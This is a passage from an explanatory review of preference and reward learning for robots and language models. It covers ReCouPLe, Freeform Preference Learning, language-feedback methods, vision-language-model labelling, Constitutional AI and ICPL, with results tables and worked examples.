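| Reason-Feature Preference | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
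| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

With two tasks, the equality version clearly did best. The inequality version was hardly better than ordinary comparisons, and with four tasks it did worse than them on Pick. Neither version did best on Pull, where the equality version had the lowest score of the five methods, 0.86, though the scores spanned only about five percentage points.

The models received each cube's colour, size and position as numbers in the first four columns, and camera images in the last. An accuracy of 0.17 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the comparison models had learned to rely on colour and chose the wrong cube because of it. ReCouPLe-EC raised the accuracy to 0.71. With images and all four tasks, both versions of ReCouPLe scored at least 0.96 on every task, including Pull, where the best alternative reached 0.83.

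To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers removed the loss that controls the remainder. Average accuracy after the colour swap fell from 0.87 to 0.73 with two tasks, and from 0.88 to 0.75 with four. Removing the limit on the aligned share as well made almost no further difference. The researchers credit both parts, but nearly all the improvement comes from keeping the remainder neutral.

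Not every comparison needs a reason. ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.78 on Pick when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, compared with 0.82 when all of them did. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised the score to 0.87. For a team deciding whether reasons are worth the extra typing, the most useful result is that 200 comparisons per task with reasons scored higher on Pick (0.73) than 2,000 without them (0.69).

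ReCouPLe also transferred to a new task to some extent. The researchers trained on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested on lifting it with no wall. The comparison model scored 0.55, barely above chance, and ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.66, a difference of about 11 of the 100 test pairs. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also did better on this task.

### How the model learns what "larger" means

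T5 already encodes much of the meaning of the word "larger", but the network that encodes trajectories must learn from the comparisons to connect that word with the size of a cube. If the larger cube were red in every task, the direction of "the cube is larger" could represent redness instead, and every loss would still be low.

The colours differ between tasks, which is probably what prevents this. The larger cube is red in Pick and blue in Place, while the reason is the same in both, so size is the simplest thing the reason could refer to. The paper makes a similar point about extracting what the tasks have in common, but it doesn't report results for ReCouPLe trained on a single task. A test with coloured backgrounds also reversed the colours between its two tasks. The equality version scored 0.71 and 0.76 on them, and the inequality version scored 0.79 and 0.90.

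A team with one task and one consistent spurious cue should therefore not expect these results. It would need some examples in which the cue and the real cause don't occur together, or a visual model that already associates the word "larger" with larger objects. Peng and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem, because its designers label the size feature by hand.

### The reasons came from a program

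A program chose every preferred trajectory and gave every reason in the ReCouPLe experiments. In the cube tasks, it always preferred the trajectory with the larger cube and gave that as the reason. For the puck, it compared the two trajectories on each component of the true reward, such as grip or progress towards the goal, and picked one component at random as the reason, favouring those with a large advantage. The probabilities follow the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues, with β = 1 and advantages in place of rewards.

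If the preferred trajectory led by 2 on grip, by 1 on progress and by 0 on height, the program would mention grip 67% of the time, progress 24% and height 9%. This imitates a person who usually gives the main reason and sometimes a minor one. But the program calculates these advantages from the reward that produced the choice, so its reasons are accurate, while a person's may not be. The experiments show that ReCouPLe makes good use of correct reasons. The paper lists noisy reasons and tests with real people as future work.

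### Do people know why they chose?

Psychologists have doubted since at least 1977 that people can accurately report the reasons for their choices. That year, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They attributed their choices to differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

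In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to each compare 20 pairs of AI answers and choose the better one in each pair, the kind of work used to train language models. For some pairs, they then had to explain their choice with the chosen answer in front of them. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Workers objected in only 18 of these 200 cases. One person chose an answer about the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of a factually wrong sentence that appeared only in the other answer.

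| What the explanation referred to | Cases |
|---|---|
| The worker noticed the swap | 18 |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| The answer they had rejected | 42 |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 |

The 42 explanations based on the rejected answer are not the reasons for the original choice. The 69 based on the chosen answer suggest that people often remember something about the answer they chose, even when they miss the swap. Vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", are a practical problem even if sincere, because they don't identify a feature of the answer. Language models did the initial sorting of the explanations, which may have introduced some errors.

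These figures show that people can write a convincing reason by looking at whatever is on the screen. They are not an error rate for ordinary explanations, because real annotation tools don't swap answers. PREDILECT's interface kept the chosen video in view while people explained their choice. This helps them remember the details, but it also makes it easy to describe the video instead of the reason for choosing it. The workers in Wu's study may also have had weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

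Evidence from more familiar choices is much more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes described by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. The average correlation between the ratings and the estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between real movies, it was 0.57.

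About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. With those participants excluded, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. When other people were paid to work out the weights from the same choices, their correlations averaged 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. So participants weren't just looking back at their choices and guessing. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44 for homes. That was closer to earlier research, for which *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights measured in different ways.

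These conditions favoured self-knowledge. The attributes were listed, and the researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing. A person comparing two robot videos has no such list and may not have noticed what made one look better. Participants also reported their general priorities over 100 choices, while ReCouPLe needs the reason for each choice. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including reasoning ability and how much insight people thought they had, reliably predicted accuracy, so a team can't easily use a questionnaire to find people who explain their choices reliably.

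### When the reason is wrong

A wrong reason can do more harm than no reason. In the earlier example, suppose the person chose A for what the first number measures, but gave a reason that points along the second, (0, 1). The aligned rewards are now 1 for A and 4 for B, so the aligned part gives that choice a probability of only 0.05. Training will raise A on the second number, even though it played no part in the choice. The equality penalty, now (3 − 1)² = 4, will push the two trajectories together on the first number, shrinking the difference that led the person to choose A. An ordinary comparison loss would have allowed either number to explain the choice.

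Reasons on a quarter of the pairs worked nearly as well as reasons on all of them, so a team can let people skip the reason when they aren't sure. The team can also name a quality first and ask which trajectory is better in that respect, so people don't have to explain their choice afterwards. The most direct way to check a free-form reason is to ask for another comparison. Someone who says "because it's larger" can be asked to choose between a large blue box and a small red one. If they pick the large one, their choice supports the reason and gives the reward model a comparison it lacked, one that separates size from color.

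## Comparing behaviour along qualities named in words

Some pairs of behaviours are hard to rank overall, and Torne and colleagues report that such pairs make people's answers noisy. In their example, a robot has to put a slice of toast on a plate. In one video it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula properly but then drops the toast. It is much easier to say which attempt was cleaner than which was better overall.

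The two cup videos show how much an overall choice can hide. Suppose each quality has its own reward, and the quick video leads by 1.5 on speed but trails by 2 on care. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts these answers:

| Question | Reward of quick video minus slow video | Predicted chance of choosing the quick video |
|---|---|---|
| Which is faster? | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| Which is more careful? | −2 | 0.12 |
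| Which is better overall, if the two rewards simply add up? | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Most people would agree about speed and most about care, but overall they would split 38 to 62. Two nearly identical videos, differing by +0.1 on speed and −0.6 on care, would produce the same overall split. The last row also assumes that a point of speed is worth as much as a point of care, which may not be true.

A person can watch one attempt and say how the next should differ in named qualities, or watch two attempts and pick the better one on each quality.

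### Remarks about a single attempt

A comparative remark such as "Stay farther from the laptop" names a quality and a direction. To use it, the robot has to know what change in behaviour the sentence describes. Yang and colleagues teach it this beforehand, using pairs of trajectories with a sentence on how the second differs from the first. As in ReCouPLe, the method represents each trajectory by an embedding φ and each sentence by a T5 embedding ψ. Training minimises:

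loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

The loss is low when the vector from trajectory A's embedding to trajectory B's embedding points in the same direction as the sentence's embedding. An extra term discourages trajectory embeddings longer than 1 and keeps sentence embeddings close to length 1. After training, adding a sentence's embedding to a trajectory's embedding gives roughly the embedding of a trajectory changed in the way the sentence describes.

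The researchers tested this on two simulated robot arms, one lifting a cube and one pressing a button. On new pairs, the sentence pointed in the right direction 84.9% of the time for the cube and 82.9% for the button. When they kept T5 fixed and trained only the trajectory network, accuracy fell to 76.3% and 73.4%.

#### Improving the current attempt

The simplest use of a remark is to find a better trajectory immediately. The robot searches a stored set for the trajectory whose difference from the current attempt best matches the remark.

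Suppose the first number in each embedding stands for speed and the second for distance from the laptop. The robot has three trajectories: quick and close at (0.8, 0.2), slow and wide at (0.2, 0.8), and fairly quick and wide at (0.6, 0.7). It shows the quick, close one, and the person says "Stay farther from the laptop", with embedding (0, 1). Switching to the slow trajectory gains 0.6 in that direction and switching to the fairly quick one gains 0.5, so the robot picks the slow one. (The actual method also divides by the lengths of the trajectory embeddings, which doesn't change the order here.) The person then says "Move faster", with embedding (1, 0). The quick, close trajectory now gains 0.6 and the fairly quick one gains 0.4, so the robot returns to the trajectory it started with. It never shows the fairly quick, wide one, which would have satisfied both remarks.

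In 100 simulated runs of 15 remarks each, the trajectories consistently improved but stayed below the best available. Yang and colleagues explain that each step ignores earlier remarks, so the robot can get stuck in a loop between good trajectories.

#### Learning a reward from the remarks

To remember earlier remarks, the robot can use them to train a reward model r. The embedding φ + ψ represents an imaginary trajectory, which is the attempt the person watched with the requested change. The person presumably prefers it to the original, so the usual comparison loss applies:

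explicit loss = −log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

The person could also have asked for some other change. Choosing this one suggests that it would improve the attempt more than the alternatives. The method therefore samples other sentences ψ′ from a stored list and assumes that the person would like those changes less:

implicit loss = average of −log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′))

From "Stay farther from the laptop", the reward model learns that distance is good and that more distance would currently help more than, say, more speed. The second inference resembles the way Jeon and colleagues' robot learns from what a person could have said but didn't. Using both losses worked better than using either alone.

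The imaginary trajectory in each comparison may be hard to score, though, because it can lie in a region that contains no real behaviour. The vectors for real trajectories are supposed to have a length of at most 1, but adding "Stay farther from the laptop" to the quick, close video gives (0.8, 1.2), which has a length of 1.44.

In simulation, the reward model learned faster from remarks than from comparisons and found the best trajectory sooner. But the simulated users drew their remarks from the full list of sentences, including those the network had trained on.

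#### The test with people

The study with people is more convincing. Ten participants taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon that hung above a pan, without passing over the pan. Each gave 20 remarks in one condition and made 20 comparisons in the other; half started with remarks and half with comparisons. After every five remarks or comparisons, they rated the trajectory that scored highest under the reward the robot had learned. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with remarks than with comparisons (p < 0.05).

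Participants also took 11.3% less time over each remark than over each comparison, including typing. A comparison requires watching two trajectories, while a remark such as "avoid the pan better" takes only a few seconds to type. The time per remark varied more because people sometimes had to think about what to say. Since the robot also learned more from each remark, a minute of written feedback was more useful in this kitchen than a minute of comparisons. The grid experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues didn't show which was more useful per minute.

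| Participants who found the method | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Yang and colleagues also report that remarks scored 23.9% higher on average in survey answers about things like trust and how quickly the robot adapted. This score does not measure how well the robot did the task. Ratings of the robot's best trajectory were lower after the tenth remark than after the fifth. The researchers suggest that this could be chance, or that people were more lenient at first.

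The time saving also excludes preparation. Before anyone could teach this robot, the researchers had to collect 321 trajectories and 496 sentences about its speed, its distance from the pan and its success in picking up the spoon. They warn that the robot is limited to feedback about objects in this data. A participant who cared about something else, such as keeping the spoon level, might have made no progress. In a separate test, participants gave remarks until they were satisfied or had given ten. The distribution of the number of remarks needed had two peaks, possibly because some participants liked none of the 32 stored trajectories.

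#### Choosing which attempt to show

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extend the method by choosing which trajectory to show next. The robot picks the one that maximises:

uncertainty about the remark − average uncertainty if the person's reward were known

The first term is high when the robot can't predict what the person will say. Subtracting the second term avoids trajectories that would leave the person unsure what to say. For example, if the robot doesn't know how impatient its user is, a video of a cup being moved slowly along a wide path could be a good choice. An impatient user would say "Move faster", while a cautious one might ask for even more distance. To predict what a person will say, the robot assumes that people compare the trajectory with their own ideal and mention a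 quality in which the two differ.

In simulation, this method needed fewer remarks and reached a higher reward than showing trajectories at random. With more comparisons, the comparison-trained model became worse at finding the best trajectory, though it kept improving at predicting choices between average ones. When another ten people taught the real robot, their subjective scores averaged 8.31% higher with chosen trajectories than with random ones, a modest difference for such a small group.

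### One policy for many preferences

A reward model trained on remarks still gives each trajectory a single score. If the user wants the coffee carried carefully today and quickly tomorrow, the robot has to learn a new reward and then a new behaviour.

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training one policy for many preferences. A simulated robot searches a house for an object, and the designers write a formula for each of five objectives, including safety and speed. In each training episode, the system picks random weights for the objectives, gives them to the policy as input and uses the weighted sum as the reward. Changing the weights later changes the behaviour without more training. The weights can come from a demonstration, comparisons or an instruction. Weights estimated from 25 comparisons between small groups of trajectories had a cosine similarity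 of 0.94 to those chosen by experts (1 would mean the same proportions). Weights that ChatGPT estimated from one instruction had a similarity of 0.61. When people matched the resulting behaviour to the intended situation, they were right 65% of the time for the comparisons and 60% for the instruction, where guessing would give 50%. The method also needs a formula for each objective, which would be hard to write for a quality like hygiene.

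### How Freeform Preference Learning works

Freeform Preference Learning, which Torne and colleagues at Stanford introduced in June 2026, replaces the formulas with human judgments. A person watches two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one on each of several axes, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating. For some tasks the researchers supply the axes, and for others people write their own. If two attempts are equally good on an axis, the person can say so, and training ignores that answer.

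#### The reward model

One reward model handles every axis by taking its name as text. It starts from a pretrained vision-language model with four billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 VL, and receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?" along with images from two cameras. This lets labels such as "speed", "fast" and "efficient" share what the model learns, whereas separate models would each need their own data. For a pair of trajectories judged on K axes, the loss is:

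reward loss = Σ −log σ(r(better on axis k | axis k) − r(worse on axis k | axis k))

The sum applies the earlier Bradley–Terry loss once to each of the K axes, so the preferred trajectory can differ between axes. Suppose someone picks the quick cup video on speed and the slow one on care. With the reward differences in the example, the losses are 0.20 for speed and 0.13 for care. Training raises the quick video's score for speed without raising its score for care. If the person had made only an overall choice, for the slow video, training would have raised that video's single score, rewarding even the slowness that the person may have disliked.

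The model scores the attempt after each sampled image, using everything seen so far, and adds up these scores. Unlike Robometer, it samples images at a fixed interval, which should help it estimate speed. In one recording of a robot setting a table, the learned rewards changed around when it placed each item. A reward trained on overall choices instead jumped near the end, when the robot had not completed anything important. This is only one example, but it suggests that specific questions help the model identify which part of a long attempt people liked.

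#### The policy

Once the reward model has scored every recording, the policy learns to copy the recorded actions while seeing those scores:

policy loss = −Σ log π(action at time t | observation at time t, axis 1, score 1, …, axis K, score K)

This is behavioural cloning with the scores added to the input. The policy learns from poor attempts as well as good ones because the scores distinguish them. After training, a person specifies the scores they want. The system rescales each axis to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the recordings, which makes the scores easier to choose.

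On the real robot, the policy is π0.5, the vision-language-action model from earlier sections, and its instructions include the scores. When a cube should go in the orange bowl, the instruction ends with "Blue bowl: -0.5, Orange bowl: 2.0, Yellow bowl: -0.3". Raising the blue score and lowering the orange one should send the cube to the blue bowl without further training.

#### The loop

The system can repeat the process as the robot improves:

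1. People compare pairs of recorded attempts along named axes.
2. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
3. The researchers select a set of axes for the policy, merging labels that mean the same thing.
4. The reward model scores every recording on those axes, and the policy trains on the scored recordings.
5. The robot tries the task with the new policy, and its attempts join the recordings for the next round.

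The questions can change between rounds. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, people first judged whether each fold had happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and the final alignment. People could also have changed their standards while answering a fixed question about overall quality, but the reward model would have had no information about which standard each answer used.

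### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. They ran 20 trials of each method on each task.

| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube in a bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
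| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall choices, more comparisons | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The average is 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method, which copied successful attempts. This figure comes from the real tasks alone, although the abstract gives it for the real and simulated tasks together.

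The cube task favours Freeform Preference Learning, because its policy can ask for a particular bowl. The other methods put the cube in a bowl almost at random, which would be correct a third of the time. Without this task, Freeform Preference Learning still leads by 33 points, with an average of 0.73 compared with 0.40. The evidence from individual tasks is less certain. The robot folded the shorts in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 6 for the best alternative. Equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. For the toast, the gap was 14 successes to 6, and equally good policies would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time.

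For the simulated tasks, the researchers trained each method three times. In object rearrangement, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping them. In the square task, it had to quickly put a square nut on the right-hand peg. In the reversed version, the researchers asked the same trained policies to use the left-hand peg. Throughput in the table is roughly the number of successes per 300 time steps.

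| Method | Object rearrangement (success) | Square task (throughput) | Reversed square task (throughput) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Copying good attempts more, using the average score over the axes | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Scores based on success and time | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
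| Overall choices, same number of comparisons | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

#### What the answers cost

People judged 295 pairs of toast videos and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair. They used 41 labels, which the researchers group into six topics, including hygiene, speed and plating quality. Each answer took about half as long as an overall choice, because people watched the videos once and answered several questions about them.

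Across the experiments, people answered questions about named axes about 1.85 times as fast as they made overall choices, so answering five such questions about one pair would take as long as making about 2.7 overall choices. With a fixed number of people-hours, a team would therefore compare fewer pairs but collect more answers.

### Where the gain comes from

The most useful baseline makes overall choices but gets as many answers as Freeform Preference Learning does. For the toast task, people made 1,492 overall choices for this baseline. At the reported speeds, they could have answered the 1,477 questions about named axes in the time it takes to make about 800 overall choices, so the baseline had more human time as well. (For the shorts, matching the number of answers would have cost too much, so the researchers gave the baseline more annotation time instead.)

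On object rearrangement, this baseline scored 0.79 and Freeform Preference Learning scored 0.84. The standard errors are 0.06 and 0.09, so the difference could easily be chance. Methods that used only success or demonstrations scored below 0.2. Most of the gain on this task therefore comes from asking people for preferences, and splitting those preferences into axes may add little.

The square task gave a very different result, with a throughput of 0.73 for overall choices and 1.19 for named axes. Both policies nearly always put the nut on the correct peg (95% and 100% of the time), but the overall-choice policy took 392 steps and the named-axis policy took 253. Doubling the number of overall choices from 100 to 200 raised throughput only from 0.67 to 0.73.

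This is because the demonstrations included fast and slow attempts on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. If the right peg is worth 2 points and speed is worth 1, a single score gives 0 to a slow attempt on the left, 1 to a fast one on the left and 2 to a slow one on the right. A target of 3 points would be outside the training data and wouldn't indicate what to change. With separate scores, high speed and the right peg each appear in the training data, so the policy only has to combine them. The policy trained on named axes placed the nut on the right peg faster than any of the demonstrations had.

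On the reversed task, the policies trained on overall choices put the nut on the left peg in 96% to 97% of trials, presumably because asking for a low score produces the opposite of what people preferred. But they did it slowly, perhaps because slowness also lowers the score. With only two pegs, the opposite of "right" is unambiguous. A low score cannot specify one of three bowls, and the overall-choice policies failed on the real cube task.

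Toast may be a third kind of case. Collecting about five times as many overall choices raised success only from 0 to 0.10, still below the 0.15 from copying the demonstrations. If people judge by different standards, the reward model can't learn from more answers which standard each person used.

The researchers did not train the same kind of policy on a single average of the scores from the named axes. Doing so would separate the benefit of more detailed answers from the benefit of giving the policy separate scores. Their closest baseline does average the scores, but it uses the average to decide how strongly to copy each attempt. It reached only 0.18 on object rearrangement, while the policy that received a single score from overall choices reached 0.79, so the training method probably caused much of the baseline's failure.

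The results are also stronger evidence for using separate axes than for using language. In simulation, the reward model had one output for each axis and received no text. For the real robot, the description of the interface gives predefined axes for every task except toast, although another part of the paper describes the answers for the shorts task as freeform. A useful comparison would be the robot's performance on the toast task with five axes chosen by the researchers in advance.

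Free naming can also introduce mistakes. One label in the toast task was "destroying the toast". Asked which attempt is better on that axis, one person will probably pick the attempt that does less damage, but another might pick the one that does more. The reward model would then receive opposite answers to what looks like the same question. "Keeping the toast intact" would be a less ambiguous label.

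### Choosing which scores to ask for

The policy works with a fixed set of axes. If someone notices after training that the robot is too noisy, they can use the reward model to score "quietness", but the policy was not trained on that axis, so they would have to add it and retrain the policy. ReCouPLe uses people's reasons only to improve one reward, so its policy needs no list of axes.

Someone also has to choose the target scores. A request for 2.0 on speed means two standard deviations above the average recording. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, only about 2% of recordings are that fast, and perhaps none of those are also that careful. The square task shows that a policy can combine qualities that never appeared together, but those qualities are compatible, since a nut can be placed both quickly and on the right peg. Other combinations are impossible, such as moving a very full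 cup of coffee as fast as possible without any risk of spilling. Torne and colleagues want to automate the choice of target scores in future work.

The method also doesn't provide a rule for weighing one axis against another. In the cup example, someone who values speed and care equally would choose the quick video with probability 0.38. For someone who values speed twice as much as care, the difference would be 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1 and the probability 0.73. Both people would give the same answers about which video is faster and which is more careful, so these answers can't show how much each person values speed relative to care.

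The size of the learned rewards also doesn't show how much each quality matters. Speed is easy to see, so people will usually agree about which behaviour is faster, and the Bradley–Terry model will assign large reward differences along that axis. They may disagree more about how careful a behaviour is, which produces smaller differences even if care matters more to them. Adding up the raw rewards would therefore give extra influence to the qualities that are easiest to judge. Rescaling every axis to the same spread removes this problem but makes all the axes count equally, which is also arbitrary.

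A team could first learn a reward for each axis, then ask each user to make a small number of overall choices and use them to estimate how much weight that user gives to each axis. Hwang and colleagues did something similar when they estimated five weights from 25 group comparisons, though their objectives had exact formulas. For the cup robot, the best questions would pair a quick, close trajectory with a slow, wide one and vary how much faster the close one is. If the user switches to the quick trajectory when it saves ten seconds, the extra distance is worth roughly ten seconds to them.

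## Using a language model to turn written goals into rewards or comparisons

Researchers use pretrained language models to reduce the number of answers they need from people, because the models have already learned a lot about objects such as cups and laptops and what people usually want from them. In the grid experiment, GPT-4o only translated people's comments into labels for squares. Given a written goal, a language model can also compare the agent's attempts, write the reward as a program, or pick out the features that the reward may depend on.

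### Letting the model make the comparisons

The smallest change to ordinary preference learning is to replace the human rater. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. A person writes one goal, such as "to open the drawer", and the system then repeats five steps:

1. The agent practises with the current reward model, and the system saves images of what happens.
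2. The system picks random pairs of images and prompts the vision-language model to describe both and say whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
3. A second prompt includes this description and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The system discards the −1 pairs and trains the reward model on the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss.
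5. The new reward model rescores all the agent's past experience.

The prompts are the same for every task except for the goal. The researchers tested seven simulated tasks, including pushing a ball into a goal, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. On every task except folding a cloth, the agents did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the true reward. They did better on one task, sweeping a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect that this is because the hand-written true reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

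The budget was 10,000 to 20,000 labels for every task except the cloth task, which had 500 because of a usage limit on GPT-4V. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 22 hours to give 20,000 labels.

Comparisons also worked better than asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, so the reward model probably learned to predict 0 for everything. A comparison can still show which of two poor attempts is better.

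The researchers made the three robot-arm tasks easier for the model by making the arm invisible in the images and starting the gripper close to the object. The labels were right more often than wrong on every task, but less reliable when the two images showed similar progress. That could become a problem late in training, when most attempts are good and the remaining differences are small.

#### What one sentence cannot supply

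All 20,000 labels come from a single sentence, so they can't contain more information about what the user wants than that sentence does. The goal for the glass of water included the condition "without causing too many water droplets to spill". Gemini labelled those images using its own interpretation of "too many", and collecting more of its labels would not show whether the user agreed with that interpretation.

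The two cup videos have the same problem. Their final images are equally good under the instruction, and a still image doesn't show speed. The team could add "and keep well clear of the laptop on the way" to the goal, but the person would have to think of it first. A person comparing the videos can express that preference without putting it into words.

#### Wrong labels

A vision-language model can also make the same mistake thousands of times. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that these models tend to be overconfident when they stand in for human judges. The usual loss makes confident mistakes worse, because the most surprising labels change the reward model most. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which labels pairs in the same way as RL-VLM-F, points to an alternative loss, the mean absolute error, as better suited to noisy labels. Here it is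 one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. If that probability is p, the two losses push on the reward difference with these strengths:

| p | Usual loss: 1 − p | Mean absolute error: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the second loss, a label that contradicts the reward model has little effect. This protects against occasional errors, but the reward model also learns slowly from correct labels that contradict it.

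Another approach is to send doubtful pairs to a better judge. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, first label every pair with a small, cheap model that measures how closely the images match the goal sentence. Their system, ROVED, then compares each label with the reward model's prediction. The measure of disagreement is −log p, where p is again the probability that the reward model gives to the label. Suppose the two thresholds are 0.7 and 3 (the system adjusts the lower one during training):

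| p | −log p | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.31 | Keeps the label |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | May send the pair to the judge, within a budget |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | Reverses the label |

The judge can be a person or a large vision-language model, and its answers also help train the small model. On simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched an ordinary preference-learning method with 50% to 80% fewer answers from the judge. Reusing the small model on related tasks raised the total reduction to between 75% and 90%. However, if the small model and the reward model make the same mistake, they agree, so the pair never goes to the judge.

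*Preference VLM* (2025) tested a similar filter without any human answers, and the agents did poorly. The reward model had learned from the faulty labels, so using it to filter them amplified the errors. The paper concludes that the system needs some human feedback. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) removes the reward model and trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's comparisons, but the policy still depends on those comparisons.

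### Written principles for language models

For language models, written principles can play the same part as the goal sentence. InstructGPT relied on people to compare answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic instead used about ten principles, and no human labels for harm, to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers:

1. An assistant already trained to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.
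2. The assistant criticises its answer according to a principle and rewrites it. In one example, the first answer recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the revised answer advises against this as an invasion of privacy.
3. A language model trains on the revised answers, then writes two new answers to each harmful prompt.
4. A language model chooses the better of the two according to a principle.
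5. A reward model trains on these choices together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning follows.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of this difference comes from a change in the standard. The raters who supplied the earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers, but the researchers told these crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

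The main advantage of written principles is that developers can change them and have a model generate new comparisons, whereas the 2017 system needed new human answers for each new goal. Ten principles are also short enough for people to read and understand, unlike tens of thousands of labels. But the principles don't settle every case, and which answer is preferred depends on how the model interprets them.

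The assistant still learned which answers were more helpful entirely from human comparisons, and people judged the final result. More recent training, such as Qwen3's, also mixes sources of feedback. A language model grades responses against reference answers, which work like principles written for a single question, and human preferences still matter where neither a reference nor a rule applies.

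### Letting the model write the reward as code

A language model can also write the reward function. Text2Reward (Xie et al., 2023) and Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) generate rewards as Python code. In each round, Eureka generates several reward functions, trains an agent with each, and puts the best function and its task score into the next prompt. This requires a formula for the task score, which nobody has for a goal like a natural-looking jump.

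Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, replace the score with a person's choice. ICPL stands for In-Context Preference Learning, because the choices go into the language model's prompt and the model itself doesn't change. One round works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. The system keeps generating until all six run.
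2. Reinforcement learning trains one agent with each function.
3. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst.
4. The system puts the two matching reward functions into the next prompt, with the values that each part of them took during training. It adds the values of the best functions from earlier rounds, and a summary of how the best function has changed.
5. GPT-4 writes six new functions.

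For the cup, one reward function might reward only reaching the table, while another might also subtract points for passing close to the laptop. If the person picks the agent trained with the second, GPT-4 can identify from the code how the two functions differ.

#### Counting the human answers

In each round, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45 comparisons. The person then picks the best of the five winners, which takes four more, for a total of 49.

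The main experiment simulated these answers using true task scores, so they contained no mistakes. PEBBLE, an ordinary preference-learning method, learned from either 49 or 15,000 simulated comparisons.

| Method | Comparisons | Ant | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| PEBBLE | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 writes 30 functions without feedback | None | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
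| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| Eureka | None, but receives true task scores | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30 times. In these three tasks, it did better than PEBBLE with about 300 times as many comparisons. But GPT-4 also did better than PEBBLE without any feedback, on all seven of the tasks that weren't trivially easy. Most of the advantage over PEBBLE therefore comes from GPT-4's knowledge and its access to the simulator's code, neither of which PEBBLE had. (Someone would still have to find the best of the 30 agents, which takes 29 comparisons.)

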